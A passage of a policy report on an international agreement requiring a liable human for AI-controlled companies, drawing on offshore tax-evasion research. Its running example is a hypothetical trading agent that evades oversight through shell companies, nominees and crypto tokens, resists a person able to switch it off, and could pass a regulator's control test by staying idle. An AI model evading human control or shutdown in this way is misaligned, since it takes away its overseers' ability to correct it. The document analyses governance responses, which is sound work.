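| EU Savings Directive, 2005 | Johannesen | 30% to 40% in Switzerland | Macao, Panama and shell companies, with no sign of repatriation |
| Information on request, mainly from 2009 | Johannesen and Zucman | About 11% per treaty | Havens that had no treaty with the saver's country |
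| Information on request, followed to 2017 | Menkhoff and Miethe | 27.5%, then fading | New disguises |
| Automatic exchange, to 2017 | Casi and colleagues | 11.5% in havens | Probably in part the United States |

None of these studies found a large return of money to the countries where its owners lived. The campaigns have made little difference to how much wealth is held offshore. *Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency* (Godar and Vergara, 2026) puts it at about 7% of the world's household financial wealth, a share that has hardly changed since 2001. Holding money abroad is legal if the owner declares the income, and the main achievement of automatic exchange is that more owners now do. Studies of deposits alone would miss this improvement because owners could comply without moving their money.

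### How much evasion is left

*Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* (Alstadsæter, Godar and colleagues, 2023), from the EU Tax Observatory, a research laboratory in Paris, states that owners failed to declare 90% to 95% of offshore financial wealth around 2007. Its central estimate is that 27% of this wealth, an amount equal to 3.2% of world GDP, still escaped tax in 2022. On these estimates, offshore evasion fell by a factor of about three in a decade.

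The estimate relies heavily on evidence from Denmark, where researchers worked with the tax authority and found that automatic exchange had closed about 70% of the gap. Denmark has a capable tax office and good records on its residents, so it is probably close to a best case. Tax Justice Network's *Did we really end offshore tax evasion* (2024) questions whether the Danish result holds for every country, and the Observatory's own researchers now say it may not.

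Newer data support that doubt. Parrinello reports that havens disclose about 40% less wealth under the standard than the Observatory estimates they hold. Boas, Collin and colleagues, in *Did Automatic Exchange of Information End Bank Secrecy*, collected figures from 26 countries. For the countries with the most detailed data, they estimate that the reports cover between 38% and 93% of offshore wealth. Some owners declare income that no bank has reported, so a gap in reporting doesn't always mean evasion. But for many countries the share that escapes tax could well be higher than 27%.

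Companies account for much of the problem. In an earlier sample of 16 countries, companies and similar entities held only 3% of the reported accounts but 48% of the money. About half of that money belonged to "active" companies, whose owners the bank does not have to report. A company counts as active if less than half of its income is passive (interest, dividends and rents) and less than half of its assets produce such income. The customer declares the company's status and the bank checks it, so a shell company can pass as a real business if the check is not thorough.

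Tax offices also struggle to use the information they receive about companies. They could match 82% to 96% of accounts in an individual's own name to a taxpayer, but in Denmark and Great Britain the rate for passive companies was only 60%.

### Why the later campaigns did better

Automatic reporting was probably the most important change. A treaty that provides information on request helps only a tax office that already has a suspect, and 894 requests in five years could not have deterred many evaders. When banks report every account, evaders must assume that the tax office will know about theirs.

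Wide membership left savers with fewer places to move their money. Under the 12-treaty rule, a saver could usually find a respectable haven that had no treaty with the saver's country, and each haven gained customers by signing as few useful treaties as possible. The Common Reporting Standard created about 4,000 exchange relationships between pairs of countries, which is closer to the simultaneous closure of havens that Elsayyad and Konrad recommended. Johannesen and Zucman had cited Elsayyad and Konrad's model in support of a single multilateral agreement.

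Membership alone was not enough to bring money home. In research that Parrinello summarises, strong enforcement by havens increased repatriation by as much as 73%, while weak enforcement had no effect. So penalties on banks mattered, because a haven's government has little reason to police the reports that its banks send abroad, but a bank with an office in New York has reason to fear penalties like those imposed on UBS and Credit Suisse.

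Banks have found ways to pass on their reporting duties. The standard lets a bank leave the reporting to an investment fund, trust company or other financial institution that holds the account for its clients. Leaked records show that one Isle of Man bank was not responsible for reporting 81% of the wealth it held for residents of participating countries. Some of the smaller institutions that do the reporting instead belong to the people they report on, and fines that deter a global bank have little effect on a firm with one client.

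The three changes came within a few years of one another, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. FATCA suggests that penalties can bring about the other two. It forced banks to build systems for automatic reporting, and once a haven had opened its records to the United States, it had little principled reason to refuse France.

### The minimum tax and its backstop

Automatic information exchange targets individuals who hide income, but multinational companies can often use havens legally by booking profits in a subsidiary in a low-tax country, where they may do little real work. Alstadsæter and colleagues estimate that companies shifted $1 trillion to havens this way in 2022, costing governments nearly 10% of the corporate tax they collect worldwide. In 2021, more than 140 countries and territories agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for groups with annual revenue of at least €750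 million.

The agreement does not require a haven to raise its taxes. Suppose a German group earns €100 million in a haven that taxes it at 5%. Leaving aside an allowance for local staff and equipment, the group is €10 million short of the minimum. Three sets of countries get a chance to collect it, in this order:

1. The haven can charge the €10 million itself through a domestic top-up tax.
2. If it does not, Germany can charge the parent company.
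3. If the parent's country has no such rule, the other countries where the group operates can divide the €10 million between them, in proportion to the group's employees and physical assets in each.

The third step, the backstop, prevents a group from escaping by moving its headquarters to a country that has not joined, as long as enough of its business remains in countries that have.

In Elsayyad and Konrad's model, the last haven to stay open earns the most. The minimum tax changes this for business from the largest groups, because they pay 15% anyway. A haven that refuses to collect the tax attracts no extra business from them and gives the revenue away to other governments. Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax, introduced one at 15% for large groups in 2025.

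Exceptions weakened the tax from the start. Groups can exclude a percentage of their local payroll and physical assets from the calculation, so a haven can still tax a real factory at less than 15%. The agreement also treats some tax credits generously. Alstadsæter and colleagues calculated in 2023 that a 15% tax without exceptions would have raised about 9% of global corporate tax revenue, but that the version governments had agreed to would raise less than 5%.

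American groups then won a larger exception. Governments had already suspended the backstop for profits these groups earn at home. In January 2025 President Trump declared that the agreement had no force in the United States. Congress later considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied the backstop to American companies. In June the other G7 members agreed to exempt groups with an American parent, and Congress dropped the proposal.

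In January 2026 the wider group of countries behind the minimum tax accepted this "side-by-side" arrangement. It exempts multinationals with an American parent from both the charge on parent companies and the backstop, on the ground that the United States has its own minimum taxes. Other countries may still apply a domestic top-up tax to the profits these multinationals earn locally.

The exemption leaves the first step in place but removes most of the pressure on havens to take it. If a haven declines to charge an American group's subsidiary, no other member of the agreement may collect the difference. American groups account for about 40% of global profit shifting, according to Alstadsæter and colleagues, so the exemption covers a large part of the problem the tax was meant to solve. Their revenue estimate predates the exemption and is probably now too high.

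### Rules for others

In 2000 the havens complained that powerful countries exempt themselves, and that complaint has become easier to support. The United States uses FATCA to collect data from around the world but sends back much less. Some partner countries have no agreement that obliges the United States to reciprocate. Godar and Vergara point out that even under the agreements that do, American banks do not have to report the people behind a company's account. A Mexican tax evader can therefore deposit money in Miami in the name of a shell company.

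This affects Latin America most. Its residents hold an estimated 44% of their offshore wealth in the United States. Some form of automatic information exchange nominally covers 76% of the region's offshore wealth, but the figure falls to 44% if the wealth held in the United States stays largely secret.

American company registration attracts the same criticism. In an experiment with anonymous companies, which LoPucki cites, Sharman and his colleagues found that firms in the classic tax havens followed the identification rules more often than firms in rich countries did. Those havens had been under suspicion for a decade, while nobody had put comparable pressure on Delaware.

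Poorer countries have a separate grievance, because a country must be able to send and protect data in order to receive it, and many cannot afford the systems. As a result, 48% of the offshore wealth held by residents of the Middle East and North Africa falls outside both FATCA and the Common Reporting Standard, as does 37% of that held by sub-Saharan Africans. The share for North America and Europe is close to zero.

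The American exemption has not ruined the system. The $55 billion that Casi and colleagues found is less than 0.5% of the wealth that banks and other institutions now report. However, they measured only bank deposits in the first few years, and Godar and Vergara show that the United States' share of offshore wealth has grown since 2006. LoPucki thought that rules against AI-controlled entities would fail until nearly every jurisdiction adopted them. The tax campaigns achieved a good deal despite the American exemption, but it took them almost 20 years.

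### Lessons that depend on banks and taxpayers

The displacement studies apply to AI-controlled entities with little adjustment. Savers moved deposits out of Switzerland within two quarters to avoid a 15% tax on the interest. An agent whose company faces dissolution would have a much stronger reason to move. A state that limits AI ownership and pressures host jurisdictions one at a time should expect results like those of 2009.

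The success of automatic exchange is harder to repeat, because it relies on someone other than the owner to report. If the trading agent keeps its $10 million with a broker in a participating country, the broker reports it. If the agent keeps crypto tokens in a wallet that it controls alone, there may be nobody to report them. By January 2026, 76 countries had committed to exchange data on crypto assets, according to Parrinello, but the duty to report falls on exchanges and other service providers. The reporting standard also did not cover British property, which received about 9% of the money that left havens between 2013 and 2016.

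Even a perfect report is useful only if the tax office that receives it can act on it. The standard sends data to the country where an account's owner lives, so that the country can tax that person. The trading agent's company has no human owner, so a bank would generally name the nominee instead, as a senior manager. The nominee's tax office would then receive a report of $10 million on which the nominee probably owes no tax. If the agent earned its money by selling services, the company might count as active, and the bank would not have to report anyone behind it.

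Tax evaders also had an acceptable way to comply. A Danish saver could leave the money in Zurich, declare the interest and keep most of it. An agent that has to accept a human with power over its decisions loses the independence its developer bought the charter to secure, so it has more reason to keep looking for a way around the rules.

The backstop lets one government collect tax that another has left uncollected, which works because the money is worth the same to either. Governments cannot make up for a missing human director this way. France could tax the island company's French profits or bar it from French markets, but neither would put a person in charge of the agent.

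## What an international agreement would have to contain

A government can tax the island company or freeze its accounts, but putting a person in charge of it requires a rule about who may run a company. For that rule to work abroad, states with ownership limits have to agree on who counts as the responsible person, what powers that person needs, and what happens to a company without one.

### A person who answers for each entity

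Each member state would agree to register an entity only if at least one living person is accountable for it. This requirement would have to cover foundations, partnerships and DAOs as well as companies, since founders would otherwise choose whatever form the agreement left out. Companies could still serve as owners and directors, provided the chain of owners and directors ended with a living person.

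Andres Knobel, writing in ACAMS Today, proposes that officials check that person at formation and at every change of ownership. But the trading agent's developer could pass the check and resign a week later, so the agreement would also need to bar the last responsible person from resigning until a successor accepts the post or a court appoints one. Australia already restricts the resignation of a company's last director in a similar way.

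That person will charge more if they have more to lose. Suppose the agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $30 million of harm. The company's $10 million in assets would cover part of it, and the person who signed would owe the remaining $20 million. Someone with $1 million of savings could lose all of it, an expected loss of $10,000 a year, and would want at least that much in pay. Someone with no savings would sign for less, so a rule that relies only on personal liability rewards companies for hiring the poorest candidate. Insurance for the $20 million the company can't cover would cost at least $200,000 a year, or 2% of its assets, and the insurer would want to know how the agent behaved.

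The agreement could also make it a crime to sign as the responsible person without having the power to stop the software, since prison is a threat even to someone with no money. A prosecutor would only have to show that the person who signed had no way to stop the software's trades. They would not have to prove that a human intended those trades, which is the difficulty Pablo Serdán saw in the Argentine bill.

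### Control that no register shows

States could instead ban AI systems from controlling companies. Such a ban would have to define control, and a company's filings would not show whether an AI system has it. Directors who make every decision themselves in January may by June be approving whatever an AI system proposes, and they would not have to register the change.

The Tax Justice Network distinguishes AI from software that follows fixed instructions. If a program buys gold below one price and sells it above another, the person who set the prices is in control. If a system acts with substantial autonomy, in ways its developers cannot always predict or explain, a founder who only paid for it may have no influence over the company's decisions. The distinction is sensible, but a ban based on it could also cover an ordinary investment fund that trades with a machine-learning model nobody fully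 understands.

Governments do not agree on how to define the AI models they regulate. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that 15 of the 17 jurisdictions that define general-purpose AI rely on a written description or on the kind of content a model produces. Only the European Union and South Korea add a numerical threshold. A threshold would not help much in an agreement on AI asset ownership, because a model's size does not determine whether it runs a company or only drafts its letters.

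The table compares a ban with a rule that only requires a liable human.

| Situation | Ban on control by AI | Rule requiring a liable human |
|---|---|---|
| Two companies own each other and no human holds a post in either | Forbidden, but officials must prove that an AI system decides | Forbidden, and the missing name is visible in the register |
| A hired director signs whatever the agent proposes | Forbidden, but very hard to prove | Allowed, though victims have someone to sue |
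| A founder takes the profits and leaves every decision to an AI system | Forbidden | Allowed if the founder accepts liability |
| A fund lets AI trade within limits that its managers set | Unclear | Allowed |
| An agent holds crypto tokens without a company | Not covered | Not covered |

The rule requiring a liable human is much easier to apply, and it meets most of a state's needs if its main concern is compensation for fraud. It does little to prevent the concentration of power that worries Harari, since one AI system could run thousands of companies with a paid signatory in each. Some nominees have each held thousands of directorships, so the agreement should also limit how many entities one person can be liable for. With a limit of 20, an AI system that ran 1,000 companies would have to recruit at least 50 people, any of whom might report it to the authorities.

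As a compromise, the agreement could require that the responsible person be able to stop the software, and that regulators test this ability. A regulator could tell that person, without warning, to suspend all trading for an hour. If orders continued, the person had no control. The test would expose a nominee who lacks the passwords, but not one who has them and uses them only when told to. The trading agent could also pass the test by staying idle for the hour.

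### Refusal and reporting

Members would also have to restrict foreign entities that name no responsible person. Such an entity could not sue, open an account or register property until it named one. The agreement should still recognize that the entity exists, so that its customers and others can sue it or ask a court to wind it up.

In the dispute over the broker's $2 million, an English judge would suspend the company's claim. The broker should not profit from the suspension, so the judge would need the power to make the broker pay the money into court, to be held there until the company named someone. European Union member states must recognise one another's companies, so the Union would have to legislate before Germany could treat a Cypriot company this way.

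Few companies go to court, so banks, brokers and crypto exchanges would do most of the checking. Under the Common Reporting Standard, reports go to the owner's home country, so reports on ownerless entities would have to go to the state that chartered them and the states where they hold assets. The reporting institution would also have to note in each report that it had found only a manager, so that tax offices did not mistake a nominee for a taxpayer.

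Computing providers are harder to enlist. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) suggests licences for operators of data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. The operators would have to turn away unlicensed AI firms and report customers who train the most advanced models or use them for high-risk purposes. A trading agent that runs on a few rented machines could avoid these checks. But if it depends on a commercial AI model, the supplier can see who pays, and the agreement could require the supplier to ask for a responsible person's name.

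### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues are mainly interested in how to make governments enforce common rules. Their proposal concerns the safety of advanced AI models, not ownership, but the mechanism could apply to both:

1. Governments set up an International AI Organization and agree on minimum standards.
2. The organisation audits each country's laws and its ability to enforce them, and certifies the country as a whole. It does not certify individual firms.
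3. Members ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries.
4. Members also stop exporting specialised chips and other AI inputs to those countries.
5. In the stricter version, a country must write both bans into its own law to obtain a certificate.

Punishing a state that breaks an agreement normally takes a new political decision, which each government would rather leave to another. Under the fifth step, the bans are already in every member's law, so governments would have to act together to avoid enforcing them. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the departure of a few large markets could lead others to abandon this design.

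For AI-controlled entities, the audit would examine company registries. Banks and land registries in member states would refuse entities from uncertified countries, or check them much more thoroughly. Because the certificate covers a whole country, Honduras could lose it over companies that Próspera chartered, which would give the government a reason to police the zone. A small island might not have the staff to inspect AI-run companies, but Trager and colleagues would let the organisation monitor firms on a government's behalf, and the island could use that service instead of building its own regulator.

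The "no undercut" policy used in export controls prevents a buyer from shopping around for a willing exporter. Applied to companies, it would stop a bank in one member state from accepting an entity that a bank in another had refused for having no responsible person.

The proposal is modelled on the regulation of aviation and shipping and on the Financial Action Task Force. American regulators can bar a country's airlines if its government fails to meet international safety standards, and China accepts foreign pilots' licences only if the standards behind them meet the international minimum. Trager and colleagues report that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. The share of countries that comply with the task force's 40 recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022.

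These figures are only weak evidence for certification. Aircraft improved for many other reasons, and a country can comply with the recommendations without reducing money laundering, which Trager and colleagues concede is hard to measure. It is also easier to turn away an airliner than a company whose paperwork is in order.

### Hosts that stay outside

Some hosts will refuse to join, and members would have to act against all of them at once to prevent displacement.

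Members could copy FATCA and withhold 30% of the interest and dividends that their companies pay to entities without a responsible person. This would hurt the trading agent far less than losing its broker. If it held $10 million in American shares that paid 2% a year, it would lose $60,000 a year, and it could avoid most of that by selling each share before the dividend date and buying it back afterwards.

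A better backstop would let countries act in the same order as under the minimum tax, but they would take custody of assets instead of taxing. The host country would have the first chance to make the company name a responsible person. If the host did nothing for, say, 60 days, the country where the company is managed could act, and after that any member country where the company has assets. A court in the country that stepped in would appoint a human receiver to take over the company's local assets, pay creditors and hold the rest until the company named one.

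Suppose the agent kept $6 million with a London broker, $2 million in a Singapore bank and $2 million in crypto tokens. If Britain and Singapore were members, receivers could take control of the $8 million held there. The agent would keep the tokens and would still be running.

Governments are already acquiring some of the powers such an agreement would need. On October 14, 2026, the European Union and eight members of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, signed a protocol on criminal assets. According to UA.News' *Monaco has signed the Council of Europe Protocol* (2026), the protocol lets states confiscate assets without a conviction in certain cases and freeze them urgently without notice, and gives states three days to answer urgent requests. It concerns property linked to crime, so it would not cover $10 million that an AI agent earned honestly. An agreement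 on AI-controlled entities would have to let states freeze assets solely because there is no responsible person.

### Which countries have to join

An agreement would bind the trading agent only if the agent could not easily get the same services in a country outside the agreement. United States participation would be nearly enough to control dollar payments, because most international banks need access to the American financial system. But the agent needs only one good stock market outside the agreement to buy shares, so the European Union, Britain, Japan and China, including Hong Kong, matter too. Switzerland, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates also matter because they could take the agent's money if the larger markets refused it.

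Trager and colleagues observe that a few places dominate the supply of specialised AI chips, and that using an existing model takes far less computing power than building one. A small group of countries could therefore use controls on computing capacity to make it difficult for an agent to train an advanced model, but could not stop it from running a modest one.

Company formation is the least concentrated. Any state can sell a charter, so under any realistic membership the agent could still incorporate somewhere outside the agreement. The countries where companies want to do business therefore have to enforce the agreement, much as ports inspect foreign ships. It should take effect without waiting for dozens of members, which the UN convention on ship registration requires. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group of countries might start and admit others later.

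The United States would be the most powerful enforcer, as FATCA showed, but it also supplies some of the most permissive company charters. If it stayed out of the agreement, the developer could replace the island company with two Wyoming LLCs that own each other, and Germany would find it hard to refuse to recognize them because of its treaty with the United States.

Delaware could join without losing much business, since nearly all the entities on its register presumably have a human who could sign as the responsible person. The main resistance would come from owners who want to stay anonymous. The agreement could reduce it by letting a registry confirm that a responsible person exists and release the name only to a court or regulator. Congress could impose such a rule by ordinary statute, as it did with FATCA's reporting requirements.

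A treaty looks less likely. President Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, his term for AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. But AI personhood is unpopular with American voters, so they might support a federal law requiring a human in every company. Such a law would still have to overcome the objections that weakened ownership reporting.

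### Treaties and talks as of December 2026

No international instrument yet settles whether an AI system can own property, directly or through a company. The closest is the Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template for national statutes that the UN's commission on international trade law adopted in July 2024 (UNCITRAL 2025). Under it, a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed it. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the law attributes a system's actions to the person who uses it, even if the result was unexpected. Under the accompanying guide, courts should consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The guide describes automated systems as tools with no legal personality.

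That approach would not stop the island company. A "person" in the model law can be a company, so a court could attribute the agent's contracts to the company the agent runs. The model law might even make such a company easier to operate, because it confirms that contracts are valid without human review. But it does not override other laws on the use of automated systems, so a state could adopt it and still require a responsible human.

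The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law opened for signature in September 2024. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States, but only the European Union had ratified. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reports that the convention needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe member states. The Union is not a member state, so all three of those ratifications are still missing.

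Parties also have some choice in how they apply the convention to private companies. Norway has promised to apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies, while Ukraine has promised only "other appropriate measures". Portfolio notes that the conference of parties would be neither a court nor an authority that can impose sanctions. The convention deals with harm to human rights and democracy and has no rule on whether a company needs a human owner or manager.

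The Financial Action Task Force's anti-money-laundering standards have much stronger enforcement. But they do not prohibit companies without a beneficial owner, and banks can record a senior manager instead. That exception is reasonable for a charity or a company with thousands of small shareholders. The task force could keep it but require the manager to accept liability and have the power to stop any software that runs the company. This amendment might achieve more than a new AI treaty because governments already fear being put on the task force's grey list.

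In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The agenda before the November meeting in Shenzhen covered avoiding misunderstandings, testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and warning each other of serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. On November 19, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA reports that no written statement included the agreement. None of these accounts mentions property or company law.

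The UN General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2025 and scheduled the first meeting for July 2026 in Geneva. Its mandate includes accountability and human oversight in general terms but does not mention ownership by AI, and the dialogue cannot make binding rules.

### Objections and replies

Host governments will object that other countries have no right to rewrite their company law. Members can answer that they are deciding only who may use their own courts, banks and land registries. That answer is convincing only if members apply the same rule to their own companies, which the OECD's members did not do in their first campaign against tax havens. Small states would also want a say in the rules. Trager and colleagues propose giving board seats to countries with and without advanced AI industries, and an agreement on companies would need seats for the small states whose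 registries stand to lose fees.

Another objection is that some autonomous firms would be useful. A responsible person with full powers could, for example, sell the collection of the self-running digital archive that Bayern and his colleagues imagined. The agreement could limit that person to stopping unlawful acts and paying valid debts. It could also exempt small entities, but if the limit were $100,000, the trading agent could cheaply divide its $10 million among 100 of them. Exempting particular activities would be safer, because an archive that cannot trade, borrow or own other companies poses little danger, whatever its size.

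Strict rules might also push agents out of legal forms. An agent that cannot have a company without a human supervisor may keep its money in tokens and deal only with people who ask no questions. Its victims would then lose the registered defendant that Milei wants them to have. The Tax Justice Network also describes a case in which a user asks an open-source AI system to make money and the system decides on its own to set up companies. The user may own nothing the system creates, but a court applying UNCITRAL's factors might still attribute the system's contracts to the user.

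This objection is weaker for agents that intend to commit fraud, since few of them would register anyway. The agreement could make registration more attractive to honest agents by not penalizing past trading without a responsible person and by limiting that person's powers. If the responsible person could only block illegal trades, the trading agent might well accept one in return for a bank account and access to the courts. If that person could also spend the $10 million or switch the agent off at will, the agent would have much more reason to stay with tokens.
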